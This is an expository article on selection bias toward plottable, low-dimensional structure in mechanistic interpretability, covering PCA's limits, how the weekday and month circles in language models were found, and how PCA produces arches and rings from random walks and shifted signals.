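# Selection bias toward low-dimensional, plottable structure in interpretability research

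## How activations become plots, and where selection can enter

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it produces its outputs. These numbers come in lists that can be thousands long, which is too many dimensions to visualize directly, so researchers often compress each list to two or three coordinates and study the resulting plot. Some of the field's best-known findings were presented this way, including the circle formed by language models' representations of the days of the week.

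Selection bias arises when the chance that a case enters a sample depends on the property under study. For example, a net with a wide mesh catches mostly large fish, even if most fish in the lake are small. In interpretability, the worry is that researchers more easily find, believe and publish mechanisms that make a good picture, which would make networks look more low-dimensional than they are. A serious objection is that networks may really store many concepts in a few dimensions, in which case the plots reflect their actual structure.

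### Activations, features and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds one list of numbers per token, called the activation vector. This vector can be read as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) notes that GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is easy to handle, has 768 entries per token. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 7,168, and the largest in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 16,384.

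A feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction or a small subspace of its activations. For example, "this text is in French" could be a feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) acknowledges that the term has no settled formal definition. This is a problem when counting features.

In superposition, a model stores more features than its activation space has dimensions by giving them directions that are not fully perpendicular. When two features' directions overlap, one adds an unwanted signal to the reading of the other, which is called interference.

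If networks use superposition, a method that returns at most one direction per dimension will miss most features. This is why many researchers turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a large dictionary and nearly all the z's are zero. The SAE in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* has 24,576 directions for GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Its output lists separate directions but doesn't describe how they are arranged relative to one another. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether the directions for the twelve months form a ring has to check that separately. Sharkey and colleagues count this unexplained geometry among the method's limits.

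A plot alone does not show whether the network uses the structure in it. To determine that, researchers need to intervene by changing part of an activation vector during a run and measuring the effect on the output. For example, *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) subtracts the terms zⱼdⱼ of chosen SAE features from the activation at every token. Removing part of an activation this way is called ablation, and adding a vector along some direction is called steering.

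### What principal component analysis keeps

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to plot activation vectors. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in *Principal component analysis*, it finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the next such direction perpendicular to it, and so on.

Suppose a researcher records GPT-2 small's activation vectors at one layer for 5,000 tokens, giving a table with n = 5,000 rows and 768 columns. Subtracting each column's mean centres the points at zero and gives the data matrix X. The covariance matrix S = XᵀX/(n − 1) is a 768-by-768 table whose entries measure how each pair of columns varies together. For any direction a of length one, the variance of the points along a is aᵀSa. Maximising this variance while keeping the length of a at one leads to the equation Sa = λa. Its solutions are the eigenvectors of S, the directions that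 S scales without turning, and each eigenvalue λ equals the variance along its eigenvector.

These 768 directions are all perpendicular to one another. Ranked by λ, they are the principal components. A component's explained variance is its λ divided by the sum of all the λs. To make a scatterplot, the researcher plots each point's position along the first component horizontally and its position along the second vertically. No other flat picture has a smaller sum of squared distances to the original points.

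The plot discards each point's position along the other 766 directions. Projecting points onto a plane can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them, so two groups that are separate in the plot are also separate in the full space. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be far apart along a discarded direction, whether it ranked third or three-hundredth. Similarly, points that form a ring in the plot may form a coil in the full space.

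The share of variance that a plot leaves out varies widely. In Jolliffe and Cadima's example of nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, the first two components explain 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so a plot of them leaves out only 4.5%. For language models, Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, counted the components needed to reach 90% of the variance at the final layer. The count was 2 in GPT-2 small, 309 of 512 in Pythia-70m, which is a smaller model, and 723 of 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common, if subjective, threshold for how much variance to keep, but add that people often keep just two or three components anyway so that they can plot them.

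Even a high percentage of explained variance doesn't guarantee that the plotted directions matter to the model. Quemy found that the two directions with 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small carry almost none of what the model needs to predict the next token. A leading component may also just track the length of the vectors. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) checks for this by correlating the first component with vector length at one layer, then repeating the PCA after scaling every vector to length one.

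Selection can enter before any of this arithmetic, when researchers choose the inputs. If they plot one average activation vector for each day of the week, the seven points span at most six dimensions after centring, so the first two components must explain at least a third of the variance, whatever the network does. A circle of weekdays visible in that plot could easily disappear in a plot of 5,000 mixed tokens, where the leading components reflect other differences between tokens.

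### Warnings from 2017 and 2020

*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (Offert, 2017) argues that a visualization of a network already contains interpretation, because someone has to reduce the high-dimensional space to human terms, usually three dimensions at most. Offert had in mind images that show what most excites a given neuron in an image-recognition network. These images also need regularization, meaning extra constraints that push the result toward natural-looking pictures, because without them the procedure often returns noise. Offert advised showing many images of a network's internal states instead of single ones.

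Three years later, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned of the "seductive allure of visualization". They argued that a vivid graphic makes people feel they understand something whether or not the graphic is faithful, and that inspection by eye invites cherry-picking and can work as a Rorschach test for the researcher. They also argued that people retreat to low-dimensional signals because high-dimensional spaces are hard to think about.

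Their illustration is the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In one or two dimensions, most of the points lie near the centre. In many dimensions, nearly all of them lie in a thin shell around the centre, which the two-dimensional picture does not suggest. In 768 dimensions, with a variance of one along each, the shell's radius is about 28, and very few points are more than two units inside or outside it.

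The paper is only indirect evidence about PCA plots, though, because its case studies were single neurons and saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an input that supposedly drive a decision. The most damaging result it reports came from Adebayo and colleagues, who in 2018 replaced networks' learned parameters with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. That doesn't make a circle in a PCA plot an artefact, but the same test can be applied to PCA plots. The recommendation that Leavitt and Morcos drew from such cases also applies. They advised using intuition to form a hypothesis that could fail, then taking measurements to test it.

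### Four claims that go by one name

"Bias toward the plottable" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

Selection can enter through limited search, when researchers look only for low-dimensional structure. Every analysis begins with a decision about what to analyse. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even methods that work without labels assume which parts of a network are worth studying. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) hints at what such assumptions can miss. It uses a variant of the autoencoder, trained on one layer of the language model Qwen 3.5, that can pick up curved and multi-dimensional structure. It reports that much of the structure is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated geometries that researchers commonly miss. This supports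 the worry about limited search, though it also suggests that low-dimensional structure really is common. Even when limited search misses some structure, that alone doesn't make any published finding false.

A second claim is that the method produces false findings by drawing shapes that are not there. The points in a PCA plot come from the data, so the error lies in what a reader infers from their pattern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how easily this happens. The paper feeds 300 film-review sentences to an untrained copy of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. It then correlates each principal component at each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations pass the usual test of statistical significance, as about one in twenty will by chance, and a standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. The untrained network is a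 null model, meaning data or a network without the structure being studied, put through the same analysis to show what the analysis produces by itself. The danger is greater with nonlinear plotting methods that mainly try to keep neighbouring points together. They show clusters well, but *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) warns that they sometimes suggest clusters where none exist.

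The method may also hide real structure. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on new inputs. Yet at the layer before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%, so the leading components sorted the points by the easy property and showed no clear trace of the hard one. A null model can't catch this kind of error because the plot contains no suspicious pattern to test, so finding it requires measurements outside the plot.

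The final claim, failed transfer, is that what researchers find in small, plottable systems does not hold in large ones. Much of the theory of superposition comes from toy models, which are small networks trained on an artificial task so that researchers can fully examine how they work. Some have only two internal dimensions. A plot can show both, so no component is hidden and no projection can mislead. The doubt is whether findings from two dimensions extend to thousands, an extrapolation that fails for the Gaussian.

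### How far selection could distort the record

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect of limited search could be. Suppose a network contains 1,000 mechanisms, of which 10% are plottable, and researchers find half of the plottable ones and 2% of the rest. They correctly report 50 plottable mechanisms and 18 others, so about 74% of the reported mechanisms are plottable, compared with 10% of all the mechanisms in the network.

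In general, the odds that a reported mechanism is plottable equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates. Here the true odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 25, which gives 25 to 9, but readers of the published record can see only the product. The same 74% would appear if half of all mechanisms were plottable and researchers found them 2.8 times as often as the others, or if 74% were plottable and there were no bias. So two people can agree about every published paper even if one thinks networks are mostly low-dimensional and the other thinks researchers are looking only where structure is easy to see. Adding 20 plots whose shapes are artefacts of the method would raise the plottable share of the reports to about 80%, and 20 of the 88 reports would be wrong.

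Separating the true share from the detection rates would first require records of what researchers looked for and failed to find. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) provides a rare record of this kind, for models trained on gene activity rather than text. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses, mostly about the geometry of the models' activations, and logged every result. Of the 111 hypotheses that Kendiukhov sorted by subject, about 27 were positive against their main null model, 21 were inconclusive and 63 were clearly negative. Fewer than 15 survived the strictest controls. If only the successes had been published, readers would have seen 27 findings and none of the 63 failures. A log like this can show how often geometric hypotheses succeed, but not how many mechanisms of other kinds went unexamined.

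Measuring detection rates requires networks whose contents are already known. Such networks are not hard to build. Quemy, for example, embedded two- and four-dimensional signals in spaces of 64 and 512 dimensions and checked that the method recovered the right number of signal dimensions. To test for the bias itself, researchers could plant equal numbers of plottable and unplottable mechanisms, give the networks to analysts who don't know which are which, and count how many of each kind they find. However, planted mechanisms may differ from those that training produces. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as one mechanism, which is no more settled than what counts as one feature.

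The last filter is publication, and researchers have tried to measure its effect in psychology. Scheel and colleagues (2021), cited in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the outcome. The share of positive results was 96% among 152 ordinary papers and 44% among 71 Registered Reports. Part of that gap may come from the kind of hypothesis researchers choose to register, so it doesn't measure suppression alone. The equivalent in interpretability would be a set of studies in which researchers committed to publishing a plot before they knew its shape.

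## How the weekday and month circles were found

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles of weekdays and months by searching through thousands of groups of SAE directions, most of which showed nothing they thought worth reporting. Their paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, questioned the common assumption that language models represent each concept along a single direction. They looked for features that need at least two dimensions and found that GPT-2 small places the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century around rings. Mistral 7B, a larger model, has similar rings for days and months, and moving its activations around the weekday ring changes its answers to questions about dates. The paper gives some of the figures for how many groups the team examined, and a forum comment by one of its authors gives the rest, so readers can compare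 the number of finds with the size of the search.

### From dictionary directions to plots

Suppose a model stores the day of the week as an angle on a circle. An SAE could rebuild every point on the circle from two directions that span its plane, but both would be active on nearly every weekday token, and SAE training penalises active directions. The SAE does better with many directions spread around the circle, because each token then activates only a few of them. Neighbouring directions are separated by small angles, so Engels and colleagues looked for sets of directions with high cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

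For GPT-2 small, the researchers divided the roughly 25,000 directions of an existing SAE for layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. They used spectral clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups based on how similar they are to each other. Their SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B had 65,536 directions, which made that algorithm hard to run. Instead, they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, deleted every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each set of directions that remained connected as a cluster. This produced about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 directions each.

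They then passed activation vectors through the SAE and, for each cluster, kept only the terms zⱼdⱼ that belonged to it. They dropped tokens that activated none of the cluster's directions. For the weekday cluster, this removes most of the other information in the full vectors, so variance from thousands of unrelated features is much less likely to hide the weekday circle than in a plot of mixed tokens.

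Finally, the team ran PCA on each cloud and inspected plots of the first four components by eye. The rings usually appeared in components 2 and 3. The first component tracked how strongly the cluster was active, which also set the radius of the ring, so Engels and colleagues suggest viewing the whole shape as a cone. A plot of components 1 and 2 alone would have shown the cone from the side. In Mistral 7B, tokens about the weekend fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January. A plotting artefact would be unlikely to put those tokens in the right places.

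Before using the method on language models, the team tested it on artificial data. They placed two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, trained an SAE with 64 directions on the points, and recovered both circles almost exactly. This is good evidence that the method can find circles in a simple setting. The test didn't measure how often the method finds other structures, because the team planted only circles.

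The choice of clustering method also depended on what the plots showed. According to the forum comment, the team found interesting clusters when they grouped directions by cosine similarity, but not when they grouped them by how often they were active together. For Mistral 7B, they compared cut-offs for the links by how well each reproduced the weekday cluster they already had. This test would not have favored a cut-off for bringing together the pieces of a structure that can't be plotted.

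### Two scores for a flat cloud

A cloud of points that fills a plane may still consist of two one-dimensional features. For example, a model might represent the latitude and longitude of a place along separate directions. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts. They think of latitude and longitude this way. A feature is also reducible if it is a mixture, meaning its parts are never active together. Their example is a feature for dog breeds in which each breed has its own direction and no token activates more than one.

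Real activations rarely meet these definitions exactly, so the team defined two graded scores. The separability index of a feature f is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing a reveals about b, and the minimum runs over all rotations. In two dimensions, the team tried 1,000 angles. At each one, they sorted the points into a grid of 40 by 40 cells and computed

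I = Σ p(a,b) log [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))],

where p(a,b) is the share of points in a cell and p(a) and p(b) are the shares in its column and row. A score of zero means that some rotation makes the parts independent. A ring scores high because, at any angle, the horizontal position of a point leaves only two possible vertical positions.

The ε-mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

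where the maximum runs over all directions v and offsets c. In a plane, this is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight strip, whose width is proportional to the points' typical distance from its centre line. The team used ε = 0.1 for its ranking. A high value means that many points lie near one line, as they would if a one-dimensional feature accounted for them. In the team's artificial examples, a mixture had 64% of its points in the strip and a feature that was probably not a mixture had 18%.

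A true two-dimensional feature should therefore have a high S and a low M. Engels and colleagues computed both scores for each GPT-2 cluster in the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, averaged each score over the four planes, and ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M). Out of 1,000 clusters, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

That puts all three rings in the top 3%, so for circles the scores match well what people see in the plots. However, the team had already picked out these three clusters by looking at plots, so the comparison can't show how structure that nobody would recognise in a plot would score. The scores are also limited to two dimensions, like the plots. The definition of a reducible feature applies in any number of dimensions, but the team measured reducibility only in planes, to keep the computation manageable. Of the ten planes available from five components,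 they used only the four formed by neighbouring components. These pairs suit circles especially well, because the two axes of an evenly filled circle have equal variance and PCA tends to rank them next to each other.

The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. When the team instead ranked the clusters by each score separately and combined the two ranks, weekdays came 8th, years 12th and months 105th. Even under the original ranking, someone who inspected only the top 20 clusters would have missed the months. The three rings are only three of the top 28 clusters in that ranking, and Engels and colleagues say they may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters.

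### How much the search turned up

The team plotted 500 of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, those whose directions were most similar to one another on average. In the forum comment, the author listed 12 of the plotted clusters (2.4%) that might have interesting structure. Three of the 12 were the rings (0.6% of those plotted). Several of the others needed only one axis, such as up versus down, left versus right, long versus short, or Republican versus Democrat. One cluster contained the hyphens in number ranges, sorted by the first number.

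The team inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters for Mistral 7B, and only two (0.1%), the weekdays and the months, seemed clearly interesting.

The 2.4% and 0.1% figures aren't comparable because the first counts clusters that might be interesting and the second counts clear cases. Counting only rings gives 0.6% and 0.1%, but the clustering methods differed and the GPT-2 plots covered only the tightest half of the clusters. The team also clustered just one layer of each model and left about 500 GPT-2 clusters and 700 Mistral clusters uninspected. Neither figure therefore measures the share of a model's features that form circles.

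Even so, few researchers report this much about a visual search. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined 52 papers on interactive visual tools for machine learning. Twelve (23.1%) used dimensionality reduction methods such as PCA, and 16 (30.8%) used projections such as t-SNE, a nonlinear plotting method. A paper could use both, so between 16 and 28 used at least one. The papers usually demonstrated a tool with one to three examples of an insight it had supposedly produced, but generally didn't explain how those examples were chosen. Subramonyam and Hullman name one exception, whose authors noted that they had explored many possible analyses before choosing which to present.

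The survey sampled tool papers, not mechanistic interpretability research as a whole, and many of the tools were for image-recognition networks. It still shows that two-dimensional projections are common in related work, and that readers of that work usually can't calculate a success rate like the ones above.

### The streetlight argument and its replies

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Jake Mendel argued that such geometry is not rare, although only a few of about 2,500 inspected clusters formed rings. The post disputed the view that a list of a model's features, perhaps with the correlations between them, is enough to explain its activations, and that the exact placement of the features' directions hardly matters. The weekday ring is a counterexample, because such a list would leave out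 the calendar order.

Mendel argued that the circles are probably "the rule not the exception". The argument relies on the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look, which is named after a joke about a person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. The circles are unusually easy to see because they lie in two dimensions. Researchers also knew to look for them, because earlier work had found circles in small networks trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Mendel reasoned that if people have found mainly the structure that was easiest to see, much more may exist that is harder to see.

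A search that can detect only circles gives no evidence about whether other structures exist. The argument is therefore right that finding only circles doesn't rule out other structures, but its claim that they are everywhere needs separate support.

Mendel also observed that when researchers train larger SAEs, a single feature often splits into several related ones whose directions lie close together. And when they plot SAE directions with UMAP, another nonlinear method, they see rich patterns instead of the random mess Mendel would expect if placement carried no information. Both observations make it unlikely that the directions are random. They are weaker evidence for complicated geometry, since groups of related features would be enough to produce them. The UMAP plots are also two-dimensional, and methods of this kind can suggest clusters where none exist.

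The search record's author replied that interesting geometry "didn't seem ubiquitous" in the models, SAEs and method the team had used, but agreed with Mendel that features are not simply independent, nearly perpendicular directions. The author also acknowledged that the methods might be too limited, the models or SAEs might be too small, or the geometry might be there without being obvious in PCA plots.

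Another commenter disputed the suggestion that researchers see circles because they have learned to expect them, arguing that circles follow from the mathematics of modular addition, which includes adding days of the week. To represent this addition with linear maps, one assigns a map to each number of days so that applying two maps in succession is the same as applying the map for the sum of their numbers. With seven days and real numbers, the only basic options besides leaving everything in place are rotations of a plane by one, two or three sevenths of a full turn per day. All three put the days on a ring, though only the first puts them in calendar order. Circles should therefore appear repeatedly in anything that involves such arithmetic, whether or not researchers expect them.

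This is a good reason not to treat the recurrence of circles as a sign of bias. But most concepts do not repeat in a cycle, so the argument doesn't help establish what else the models contain. It places no limit on how many dimensions the geometry of animals, emotions or legal terms could have.

### Rare, or invisible in a plot

The search record can't settle the disagreement between Mendel and the author. Two finds in 2,000 clusters could mean that 0.1% of the clusters had interesting geometry and the team noticed all of them, or that 10% did and the team noticed only 1% of those.

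The search could miss a structure at several points. The SAE might fail to capture it, or the clustering might scatter its directions across several groups. It might lie outside the first four components, which were the only ones the team looked at. The GPT-2 clusters contain about 25 directions on average, so the points rebuilt from an average cluster can span up to 25 dimensions. Or the structure might be spread across the plotted components so that it isn't recognisable in any single plane. Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their possible explanations for finding so few interpretable cases include that most multi-dimensional features have more than two dimensions, that the clustering was too weak, and that there are not many to find.

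Engels and colleagues found one circle that ordinary PCA had missed. When Mistral 7B completes a sentence such as "Two days from Monday is", it has to represent the answer, Wednesday, at the last token. The researchers looked for a pattern in the answers among the leading principal components at that token and saw none. They then used regression to subtract everything in the activation vectors that they could predict from the starting day alone or the number of days alone. The first two principal components of the remainder at layer 25 showed a very clear circle of answers, which those two quantities had obscured.

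A flat view can also suggest a circle that isn't there. One participant in the forum discussion pointed out that someone might mistake the corners of a four-dimensional cube for a circle. From one angle, the 16 corners form two concentric rings of eight. Recognising the cube would require other views or a measurement in all four dimensions.

### A hollow sphere seen in a plane

A sphere shows how quickly structure can vanish from every flat picture at once. If points evenly cover the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a plot of any two perpendicular coordinates looks the same whichever plane is chosen, because the sphere looks the same from all sides. PCA can't find a better one.

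Consider a spot in the plot at distance r from the centre. For the points that land there, the squares of the other n − 2 coordinates must add up to 1 − r². These points form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − r²), whose surface area is proportional to that radius raised to the power n − 3. Dividing by √(1 − r²) accounts for the slant of the large sphere's surface relative to the plane. The density of points in the plot is therefore proportional to

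(1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2).

*Matrix models for circular ensembles* proves this formula and the corresponding one for any number of plotted coordinates. At n = 2, the points lie in the plane, so the plot is the ring itself. At n = 3, the exponent is −1/2 and the points are densest near the rim. At n = 4, the exponent is zero, which gives a disc of uniform density. *A Rényi entropy interpretation of anti-concentration and noncentral sections of convex bodies* (2024) states the general version of this case, in which dropping any two coordinates from an evenly covered sphere leaves an evenly filled ball. At n = 10, the exponent is 3 and the points are densest near the centre.

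The table also lists two quantities that follow from the formula: the share of points within half the radius, which is 1 − 0.75^((n − 2)/2), and the separability index that Engels and colleagues' definition would give for the plot with a very large number of points.

| Dimensions | What every plane shows | Points within half the radius | Separability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A ring | 0% | Over 1 bit |
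| 3 | A disc that is densest at the rim | 13% | 0.79 bits |
| 4 | An evenly filled disc | 25% | 0.21 bits |
| 10 | A blob that is densest in the middle | 68% | 0.01 bits |

Under Engels and colleagues' definition, the hollow sphere is irreducible in every row. No rotation splits it into independent parts, because a large value of one coordinate always limits how large the others can be. In their artificial examples, they took scores below 0.5 bits as a sign that a feature was probably separable. By that standard, the score would detect a three-dimensional hollow sphere but miss a four-dimensional one. It would miss it because the score is applied to planes, a limit the full definition doesn't have.

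A histogram of the points' distances from the centre would easily reveal the hollow sphere, because all the distances are exactly the same. In a ten-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the standard deviation of the distances is about 23% of their mean. Nobody has shown that language models arrange concepts on hollow spheres like this, but the example shows that an irreducible shape can look uninteresting when plotted from every angle.

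The same thing happens to many other shapes. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that, under suitable conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look approximately Gaussian. For projections onto a single direction, the theorem as stated by Meckes (2009), in *Approximation of Projections of Random Vectors*, requires nearly all the data vectors to have about the same length and nearly all pairs of them to be close to perpendicular. If so, and if there are many points and dimensions, the points' positions along a randomly chosen direction follow a bell curve. Meckes extended the result to several directions at once, which covers two-dimensional plots.

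For the hollow sphere, the remaining difference has a known bound. *Total variation distance* is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same region. *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (2019) quotes a 1987 result, also by Diaconis and Freedman, that this distance is at most (k + 3)/(n − k − 3) between k coordinates of a suitably scaled sphere in n dimensions and a Gaussian. For a flat plot, k = 2 and the bound is 5/(n − 5). In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, this is about 0.7 percentage points, so even a large sample would look like a Gaussian blob. At n = 10, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1, although the density formula already gives a blob.

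Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, showed that conditions of this kind are necessary as well as sufficient. They also covered vectors of varying length, for which most projections look like several overlaid round Gaussian clouds of different widths. They warn against concluding that data are Gaussian just because several projections look that way. Similarly, a researcher who sees only blobs in a few plots of a cluster has learned little about whether the cluster has structure.

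The theorem applies to most planes, but PCA picks the plane with the most variance, which may be an exception. If a ring accounts for most of the variance in a cluster, PCA will find it immediately, no matter how many other dimensions there are. The theorem's conditions also fail when a few directions dominate the data, as they do in the final layer of GPT-2 small, because many pairs of vectors are then far from perpendicular. Engels and colleagues kept only one cluster's terms, which makes an interesting shape more likely to dominate.

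Variance is still only a proxy for how interesting a plane is. Statisticians developed projection pursuit to search for interesting planes directly. *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings* (Duembgen, 2024) describes a version that looks for the projection that differs most from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the data. Such a method could find a ring that accounts for little of the variance, but not a revealing view of the ten-dimensional hollow sphere, which looks like the same blob in every plane.

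## Curves that PCA draws from random walks and smooth data

PCA can turn a random walk into a smooth, simple curve. Interpretability researchers often apply it to ordered points, such as a network's parameters during training or its activation vectors from layer to layer. If points close together in the sequence are more alike than points far apart, a plot of the first two components usually shows an arch. The order of the points along the arch may be real, but arches appear in so many kinds of data that they reveal little about any particular network.

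### From random steps to a parabola

In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus a random step:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

The steps ξₜ are independent, with a mean of zero and, for convenience, an average squared length of 1. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what PCA does to a walk of n steps in a space with many more than n dimensions.

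In such a space, any two random steps are almost perpendicular, so the inner product of the positions xₛ and xₜ is close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. The squared distance between them is therefore close to |s − t|. These distances vary little from walk to walk, and they determine the PCA plot up to rotation and reflection, so every such walk gives almost the same plot.

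One can find that plot by replacing the covariance matrix with the n-by-n matrix of inner products between the centred positions. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues up to a constant factor, and each eigenvector of the inner-product matrix gives the coordinates of all n positions along one component.

Let X be the table with one position per row, and let D be the matrix with 1s on its diagonal and −1s just below, so that DX gives the steps. Because the steps are nearly perpendicular, XXᵀ is close to (DᵀD)⁻¹. Away from the ends, each row of DᵀD has the entries −1, 2, −1 around the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This makes the matrix nearly circulant. In a circulant matrix, every row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Inverting or centring a circulant matrix gives another one, and they all have the same eigenvectors,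 the Fourier modes, which are sine and cosine waves. For a wave of frequency ω,

−cos(ω(t − 1)) + 2cos(ωt) − cos(ω(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos ω) cos(ωt),

so multiplying by the matrix only rescales the wave.

The ends of the walk determine which frequencies fit. In an exactly circulant matrix, the last position is a neighbour of the first, so the waves must complete whole cycles. An ordinary walk has two free ends after centring, and the waves that fit it complete half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on. The coordinate along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and the eigenvalue is

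λₖ = 1/[2(1 − cos(πk/n))] ≈ n²/(π²k²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A two-dimensional plot therefore shows 76% of the variance of a path that may have thousands of dimensions.

The shape in the plot follows from a school formula. With θ = πt/n, the two coordinates are x = a cos θ and y = (a/2) cos 2θ, where a is the amplitude of the first wave. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1,

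y = x²/a − a/2.

The second component is a quadratic function of the first, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. The walk appears to move steadily from one side to the other while a second quantity falls and then recovers. Plotting the first component against the third gives an S-shaped cubic, and plotting it against the fourth gives a W. These are all Lissajous curves, the paths of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically.

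Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the resulting curves mostly differed from the predictions by less than the width of the plotted line. Steps drawn from a more uneven distribution in 1,000 dimensions gave noisier versions of the same curves. They also simulated walks with a pull towards the origin, which shrinks each position by a fraction α before the next step. With α = 0.0001, 1,000 steps still gave nearly the same curves. With α = 0.1, which leaves less than 5% of a position's original contribution after 30 steps, the curves were unrecognisable. The arch appears when earlier positions continue to affect later ones for about as long as the recording lasts.

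### Ordered votes and shifted signals

Similar curves also appear in data without random steps. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, studied the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 questions in 2005. They used multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA that starts from a table of distances. They based the distances on how often two members disagreed, and compressed large distances because they trusted small ones more. In three dimensions, the members formed two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture.

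To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues assumed that members sit at equal intervals along a line from left to right and that each bill has a cut-off point separating yes votes from no votes. Two members disagree on a bill only if its cut-off lies between them. If the cut-offs are spread evenly, the share of votes on which two members disagree equals their distance on the line.

This model has the same geometry as the random walk. Moving from one member to the next flips the votes on the bills whose cut-offs lie between them. The vote on each bill flips only once along the line, so each step changes different votes and is perpendicular to the others. The squared distance between two voting records therefore grows in proportion to the number of places between the members, as it does with time in the random walk. PCA would plot the records along a parabola, even though the model has only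 one political dimension.

With the compressed distances, the horseshoe curls in slightly at its tips, and Diaconis and colleagues note that its second component is not a quadratic function of the first. The exact parabola is specific to the random walk, but similar arches are much more general. Diaconis and colleagues suggest that this is because the matrix is totally positive, meaning that every square block of its entries has a determinant of at least zero. By standard theory, such a matrix has one eigenvector that rises along the order and another with a single peak, and plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe.

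The order of the members was informative and mostly agreed with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group that scored members on 20 selected votes. One exception involved Republicans whom the group rated as relatively liberal. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht each took the liberal position on three of the 20 votes, but never on the same one, and they ended up far apart on the curve. The model produces the bend in the curve without any second political issue, though a reader might take the bend as a sign of one on which a party's moderates oppose both of its wings.

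Shinn's 2023 paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* gave the problem its name in neuroscience. Phantom oscillations are wave-shaped components that PCA produces from data where nothing oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* that these components can arise when signals vary smoothly over time or space, or when the same brief signal comes earlier in some recordings than in others.

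In a blog demonstration, Konstantin (2012) shifts 1,000 copies of one vector by random amounts and runs PCA on them. The leading components are sine and cosine waves, although the copies differ only in their shifts. When entries that leave one end reappear at the other and all shifts are equally likely, the covariance between two positions in the vector depends only on how far apart they are around the loop. The covariance matrix is then circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves whatever the original vector was.

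Dyer and Kording show how little principal components can reveal about their source by giving three datasets with identical components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussian clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. They also warn that gradual change over time and space is nearly universal, so very different datasets can produce similar wave-shaped components.

### Open arches and closed rings

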